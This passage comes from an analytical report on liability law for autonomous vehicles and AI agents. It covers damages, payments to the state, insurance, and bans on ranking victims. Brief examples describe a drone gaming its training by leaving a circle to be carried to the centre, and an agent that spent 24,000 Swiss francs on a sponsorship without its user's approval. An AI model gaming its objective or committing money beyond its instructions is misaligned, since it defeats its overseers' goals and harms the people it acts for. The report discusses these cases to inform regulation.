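This objection concerns how much families receive, but a deployer's incentives depend on how much it pays, and the two amounts can differ if part of the award goes to the state. Viscusi himself wants regulators and courts to use the value of a statistical life (VSL) when they set penalties. GM paid the maximum fine of $35 million for failing to report its ignition-switch defect. At the VSL of the time, the deaths it first acknowledged were valued at more than three times that amount.

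### Could high awards delay safer cars?

Robotaxis are already much safer than human drivers, so keeping them off the road can lead to more deaths. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas over 220 million driverless miles. Waymo's figures through June 2026 cover about 271 million miles and show 95% fewer such crashes, a reduction of 55. This implies that its cars had about three, compared with 58 for human drivers. The counts include every such crash, whoever was at fault.

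At that rate, if fear of liability meant that people drove 100 million miles that Waymo's cars could have driven, there would be about 20 more crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

But awards equal to the VSL probably wouldn't have that effect. If Waymo had paid $14.2 million for each of the three crashes, including any it didn't cause, the cost would have been about 16 cents a mile, or 80 cents for a five-mile ride. Smaller claims and lawyers' fees would add to this, and three crashes are so few that the true rate could easily be twice as high, but a company could still plan for that. Three judgments as large as the $243 million judgment against Tesla would have cost $2.70 a mile. Unpredictable punitive damages are therefore a bigger threat to a safe fleet than full compensation. A company that could count on paying the VSL might accept higher ordinary awards in exchange for fewer extreme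 ones.

The safety figures don't show whether the cars rank harms correctly, because they combine deaths with serious injuries. A fleet could greatly reduce the total and still accept too many deaths to avoid injuries. A little over one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, there would be about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered, which is too few to compare deaths separately.

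Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), expect juries to be harsh on autonomous cars and to award punitive damages more often and in larger amounts than in past lawsuits over defective vehicles. They also worry that makers will have to pay for crashes their cars didn't cause. An autonomous car can avoid crashes that a person couldn't, so after almost any crash, a victim's lawyer can argue that the car should have avoided it. Makers' total liability could then rise even as crashes fell. In 2017 a motorcyclist in San Francisco ran into a self-driving car from GM's Cruise division. The police report blamed only him, but he sued and GM settled.

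Their other example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car's sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, early enough to stop, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking. If Uber were excused because a human driver would have done no better, it would have one less reason to use a precaution the car already had.

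### Human drivers who pay less

Raising awards only when a machine was driving could favour the more dangerous driver. Suppose each of the 58 crashes by human drivers over the same 271 million miles led to a payment of $100,000, perhaps because that was all the insurance they had. Human drivers would pay about 2 cents a mile, while the robotaxi company, paying $14.2 million for each of its three crashes, would pay about 16 cents. Human drivers would have 19 times as many serious crashes but pay about a seventh as much, so some passengers would choose the more dangerous ride because it was cheaper.

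One remedy is to raise awards for everybody and require enough insurance to pay them. Cooter, who proposed his rule for accidents in general, expects it to raise car insurance rates sharply. He also expects fewer people to drive and the rest to drive more carefully, which would reduce accidents significantly. His reasoning is sound, but legislators would have to defend the higher premiums to millions of drivers.

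There may also be a good reason to let human drivers pay less. Arlen points out that drivers put one another at risk, so they might all prefer to receive less when they are hurt in exchange for paying less when they hurt others. This reasoning doesn't apply to robotaxis and pedestrians, because pedestrians pose almost no risk to a fleet of cars.

Another possibility is to reduce the company's payments by the same fraction for every harm. At 30% of social cost, the company would expect to pay $85,200 for swerving and $25,200 for braking, so its car would still brake. But the injured pedestrian would receive only about $2.5 million, which wouldn't cover lifelong care, and the company would spend too little on safety overall.

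Paying the company for each mile its cars drive in place of a human driver would avoid both problems. At 14 cents a mile, the payment would cancel the human drivers' advantage in this example. The company would receive it whether the car braked or swerved, so it wouldn't affect that choice. The difficulty is political, since taxpayers would be subsidising some of the world's richest companies.

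## Who should receive the money, and which choices should be banned?

A deployer's payment for a harm can differ from what the victim receives. In the two-manoeuvre example, the company expects to pay $2 million for a death, because four families in five collect an award of $2.5 million. The law could leave that award unchanged and have the state bill the company for the rest of the $14.2 million after every recorded death. If a family never sued, the state would bill the company for the full sum. The company's expected cost would then be $284,000 for swerving and still $80,000 for braking, so the car would brake.

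Economists call this separation decoupling. Some would go further and give the victim nothing.

### Roads with only autonomous vehicles

Shavell imagines roads where every vehicle drives itself and every accident is a collision between two cars. A collision costs each owner $25,000, so it costs society $50,000. The owners affect the number of collisions by how safe a car they buy and how far they travel.

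Suppose one owner, A, could prevent 0.025 collisions on average by spending $1,000 more on a safer car. That would save society $1,250, so A ought to buy it. Whether A buys the car depends on who pays whom after a collision.

With no liability, A bears only A's own loss. The safer car saves A $625, so A doesn't buy it.

Under ordinary strict liability, A's manufacturer pays the other owner $25,000 and recovers the money by charging A a fee for each mile. The other car's manufacturer compensates A. The safer car lowers A's fee by $625 and saves A nothing else, so A still doesn't buy it.

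Under Shavell's rule, A's manufacturer pays the same $25,000 to the state. Because nobody compensates A, the safer car saves A $625 in fees and another $625 in A's own losses, so A buys it.

| Rule | A's uncompensated loss | A's share through the fee | Cost of a collision to A | What the safer car saves A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $625 |
| Manufacturer pays the other owner | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $625 |
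| Manufacturer pays the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $1,250 |

The same thing happens with travel. Another 1,000 miles in the cheaper car causes $750 of expected harm, but A bears only $375 of it unless the money goes to the state.

In Shavell's account, a manufacturer that pays $25,000 for every crash would build cars no safer than one that pays nothing, because buyers who can't expect compensation will demand safe cars. Ordinary liability removes that pressure from buyers, but the payments give the manufacturer an equal incentive to make its cars safe.

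A negligence rule would do better than ordinary strict liability on safety, because A would buy the safer car to avoid the fees that come with a substandard one. But A would still travel too much. Courts would also have to decide how well a sensor should detect black ice or how much testing a new material needs. Under strict liability to the state, the manufacturer makes those decisions and pays if it gets them wrong.

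### Where the model stops working

Some of Shavell's assumptions, such as equal losses for both owners, matter little. If one owner loses $25,000 and the other $20,000, ordinary strict liability makes each pay for the other's loss, so the average payment is still half the total loss.

A more important assumption is that buyers know how safe each car is. If they don't, a manufacturer with no liability has little reason to make its cars safe, and ordinary strict liability is clearly better than none. Payment to the state would then have no safety advantage, because buyers couldn't respond to the losses they were left to bear.

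The model also leaves out rented vehicles, and a robotaxi ride is a kind of rental. Shavell notes that if the two owners made their decisions together, charging each for the whole collision would make them spend too much on safety and travel too little. A company that ran most of a city's robotaxis would be in that position. When two of its cars collided, it would pay the state for the harm to both sets of passengers. It would also have to lower its fares to attract people who knew they would get no compensation.

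Most importantly for robotaxis, the argument for paying damages to the state is weak when the victim is a pedestrian. A pedestrian suffers nearly all the harm when a car hits her, so a company that compensates her in full already bears the whole cost. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability, with a defence if the victim was careless, may work tolerably well when one side does the harm and the other suffers it. But damages leave out much of the harm to pedestrians, and paying the same inadequate sum to the state wouldn't fix that.

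Victims would need another source of money. Shavell points to insurance that people buy for themselves, which he says costs less to run than the tort system. That works for a dented car, but many pedestrians don't have insurance that would pay for 40 years of care. Uncompensated victims also have no reason to report an accident. In Shavell's example, the two owners would together save $50,000 by hiding their collision. He expects electronic records to prevent this, which seems reasonable if the state doesn't receive the records through the deployer.

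Gerhard Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Verhicles?*, calls payment to the state "outlandish" and thinks lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it. He also says that if Shavell is right, liability law has been developing in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years. This objection is a reason to check the theory carefully, but it doesn't identify an error in it. A top-up like the one in the two-manoeuvre example is much less radical, because victims keep their claims.

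### Will victims still sue?

*Decoupling Liability* (Polinsky and Che, 1991) proposes separating what the company pays from what the victim receives for a different reason, to save legal costs. Suppose that 80 of every 100 victims sue for an award of $100,000, and the company spends $20,000 defending each case. An accident costs the company $96,000 on average. If the award fell to $50,000 and only 50 victims sued, the law could keep that average at $96,000 by making the company pay $172,000 per case, with $122,000 going to the state. The company would be just as careful, and 30 fewer lawsuits would save it $600,000 in legal costs. The victims who no longer sued would also save their own legal costs but would receive nothing.

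Polinsky and Che conclude that the defendant should pay as much as possible, and that the victim's award should be set to produce the right number of lawsuits. When Polinsky and Che wrote, some states already did something similar with punitive damages. Victims kept 67% of the punitive damages in Colorado, 40% in Florida and 25% in Iowa under certain conditions.

If the family's award is set too low, too few families may sue. Suppose a robotaxi company owed $14.2 million whenever a family won a case over a death, but the family kept only $1 million and just one family in five thought it worth suing. The company would expect to pay $2.84 million per death. Swerving would then have an expected cost of $56,800, compared with $80,000 for braking, so the car would again swerve despite the $14.2 million penalty.

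Polinsky and Che's own analysis suggests doing the opposite for deaths. When the harm is very large, they find the victim should receive more than the defendant pays, with the government adding the difference, because each lawsuit is such a strong deterrent. They admit the extra money could tempt people to invent accidents.

Settlements create another problem. A victim who would win $50,000 at trial and a company that would pay $172,000 can both gain by settling somewhere in between. Polinsky and Che assume that the victim makes a final demand, so the company pays close to the full amount. But a large company may have the stronger bargaining position and settle for little more than $50,000. The state would therefore have to see settlements and take its share of them.

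The two sides may also spend different amounts on the lawsuit. A company facing a payment of $172,000 has reason to hire better lawyers than a victim who can win only $50,000. In *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, Choi and Sanchirico (2004) account for how the stakes affect each side's effort and, as a result, disagree with Polinsky and Che's conclusion.

Having the state bill the company directly avoids most of these problems, because the bill doesn't depend on whether anyone sues. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* sets out another option, a national fund, paid for by manufacturers, that would compensate injured people without requiring them to prove fault or win a lawsuit. The effect on the cars' choices would depend on how the fund set each company's contribution. A flat charge per car would work like the vaccine tax, which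 stays the same however many people a vaccine harms.

### What compulsory insurance can do

These payments don't matter to a company that can't make them, which is the main argument for compulsory insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that 38 American states regulate how much liability cover an autonomous vehicle must have. Arkansas requires at least $750,000 and California at least $5 million. The Arkansas minimum would cover about 5% of the official value of one death, and the Californian minimum about 35%.

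An insured company pays a lower premium for safer choices only if the insurer can observe those choices or their results. Shavell expects this to be easy with autonomous cars, since insurers could see both the mileage and the risk per mile.

In 2026, insurance prices only partly reflected how driving software behaves. Lemonade, an American insurer, charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, is on, according to PYMNTS. The discount depends on whether the software is driving, not on how it weighs a cyclist's safety against a passenger's. If an update made the car pass cyclists more closely, the owner's rate would not rise until enough claims had come in.

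Many insurers don't think they have enough data to offer even a discount like Lemonade's. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an insurers' association, wants credible figures on the frequency, severity and causes of crashes and on repair costs before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones.

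Deaths are the hardest harm for insurers to price. If one fleet caused one death per 100 million miles and another caused two, each would have to drive about 2.4 billion miles for an insurer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles by June 2026. A premium based on past claims will therefore mostly reflect dents and minor injuries.

An insurer that works closely with a deployer might learn more. Waymo's partnership with Allianz Partners for its European robotaxis covers claims handling and safety research as well as insurance (Browning, 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*). Allianz could in principle study how the cars drive instead of waiting for fatal crashes.

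Insurance for robots is newer. The Japanese insurer Tokio Marine planned to start selling a policy for AI robots in November 2026, at about 20% more than conventional industrial cover, PYMNTS reports. It pays for repairs, for injuries and damage to third parties, and for replacement workers. 이 (2026), in *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장*, says the policy is meant to make adopting robots less of a burden for companies. The Chinese insurer CPIC sells cover for humanoid robots by the day, week or month. In Britain, Tokio Marine and a broker are launching what they call the country's first household policy for humanoid robots, according to O’Hanlon (2026), in *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*. If insurers charge the same for every robot of a given type, an owner saves nothing on insurance by choosing one that avoids the worse harm.

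Better data wouldn't solve the whole problem, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. Under the original payments, an insurer that knew everything about the two manoeuvres would charge $40,000 for the swerve and $80,000 for braking, so legislators would still have to correct the payments.

### Prices and prohibitions

Even if a company has to pay the correct amount, it could treat the payment as a fee that permits certain choices. Legislators may want to ban a few of these choices outright, such as directing risk towards disabled people.

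Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, contrast an economic view of legal remedies with a normative one. On the economic view, damages are a price, and a company that gains more from the conduct than it pays in damages may as well go ahead. On the normative view, the law has declared the conduct wrong, and paying damages doesn't make it acceptable. People often heed that judgment because they feel shame or fear prison. Lemley and Casey point out that a robot will be deterred only if its algorithm includes the sanction.

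Adding fines to a car's objective tends to turn prohibitions into prices. If engineers add California's $10,000 fine for blocking an ambulance, the car will block one whenever moving would cost more than $10,000 multiplied by the chance of a fine. To make the rule a real prohibition, the engineers must remove the option from the paths the car may take, or a regulator must be ready to take the cars off the road. Lemley and Casey call the extreme version of removal from the road a "robot death penalty".

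Switching a machine off can also backfire. Lemley and Casey describe engineers who were training a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they turned it off and carried it back in. The drone learned to leave the circle as a way of reaching the centre.

A ban also has to be one that a system can obey. A car cannot obey a ban on putting pedestrians at risk, because every trip carries some risk, but it can obey a ban on using a pedestrian's age in its decisions. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser make a related distinction in *When Engineering Meets Economics*. They favour fixed rules for tasks where engineers can specify the right behaviour in advance, such as stopping at a stop sign. For tasks such as merging, where the right behaviour is hard to specify but the result is easy to measure, they would control the car by its results. Trade-offs between small risks resemble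 merging, so prices suit them better than bans do.

For software agents, a ban may be easier to enforce. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the Davos conference. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. A deployer could prevent this by making the agent unable to commit money without the user's approval, which is simpler than finding the right penalty for overspending. Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where an agent went beyond its instructions. California's AB 316 already bars companies from defending themselves solely by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

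### Germany's rules on personal traits

Germany has the best-known ban on choosing between victims by who they are. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules forbid distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. They also put human life above property and animals, so a car should hit an empty parked van to save a cyclist.

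A 2021 law put some of this into the Road Traffic Act, which now requires an autonomous vehicle's system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

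Under the priority for life, a car that swerved because a death was cheaper would be hard to defend, whatever the damages were. But the law doesn't say how to compare probabilities. Taken literally, an absolute priority would make a car accept a 50% chance of paralysing someone to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone else. Engineers have to choose a sensible trade-off between these risks themselves, and a company could choose one that suited its budget.

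The ban on personal characteristics is clearer, but it has gaps. A car may have to recognise that a pedestrian is a small child to predict that she might run into the road. Using her age this way seems like good driving rather than unequal treatment. Conversely, a fleet that drove faster in poor districts could obey the ban, since it would need only a map.

### Testing whether a car obeys

A regulator could test for such behaviour with pairs of simulated scenes that differ in only one feature. To check for bias between districts, it might simulate a car approaching a pedestrian who stands between parked cars, where the car can either slow down or keep its speed. It would run the same software in two copies of the scene, one set in a rich district and the other in a poor one. Hundreds of such pairs, with different streets, speeds and weather, would show whether the location changes what the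 car does.

Suppose the car fails to slow in 10% of scenes in rich districts and 12% in poor ones. If the scenes are unmatched, the regulator would need about 3,800 from each kind of district to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Matching reduces that number because the car behaves the same way in most pairs, and only the others provide evidence of bias. Suppose it fails to slow only in the poor district in 3% of pairs, and only in the rich district in 1%. The number of pairs needed is

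n = (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²))² / d²

where s is the share of pairs in which the car behaves differently (0.04) and d is the difference between the two districts (0.02). The answer is about 780 pairs. On average, the car would fail to slow only in the poor district in about 23 of them, and only in the rich district in about 8.

A test for a reversal between death and injury could be much smaller. The regulator would change the harm instead of the victim, using scenes in which the risk of death from swerving is twice the risk of critical injury from braking. A car that used the official values should brake, and one that minimised the original payments should swerve. If random variation made the first car swerve in 5% of scenes, the chance of it swerving in three or more out of ten would be only about 1%. Swerving in nine out of ten would therefore be strong evidence that a car wasn't using the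 official values. The regulator could then vary the risks to find the ratio of death risk to injury risk at which the car switches, and infer the weights from that. A switch near 0.59 would fit the official values, and one near 4 would fit the payments.

Proving a breach would still be difficult. If a car gave less room to people in dark clothes, the cause could be its weights, or its cameras could be failing to see them. The regulator could find out which by giving the planning software a correct list of nearby people and running the pair again. If the difference disappeared, the problem would be in the car's vision, which would need a different remedy even though the people would be in just as much danger.

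A company might also design its software to behave well only in tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. Comparing the simulations with records from real streets would make that harder. A regulator that tested 20 independent features at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It should therefore repeat any test that a car fails. With millions of simulated pairs, even trivial differences would be statistically significant, so the law needs to set how large a difference counts as a breach.

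### Bans that cost lives

The most serious objection to a ban is that obeying it can kill more people. Suppose a robotaxi must take one of two paths, one with a 10% chance of hitting a man of 80 and the other with a 10% chance of hitting a woman of 20. At the car's speed, a collision would kill him 20% of the time and her 5% of the time. The path toward her therefore carries a 0.5% risk of death, and the path toward him carries 2%. A car that couldn't use age and picked at random would average 1.25%, two and a half times the lowest possible risk.

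Many people would still prefer the ban, partly out of squeamishness but also because a car that always hit whoever was more likely to survive would put young and healthy people at risk for being sturdy. It would also swerve towards cyclists who wear helmets, punishing them for being careful.

The number of people at risk is harder to ignore than their personal traits. The German commission forbade setting one victim off against another, but it also said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justified. Engineers could read those statements as either forbidding or allowing a car to hit one person to avoid hitting five. A legislature could settle this by letting cars count people but banning them from ranking lives by anything else. A car could then hit one person instead of five, but it would have to treat a man and a woman alike.
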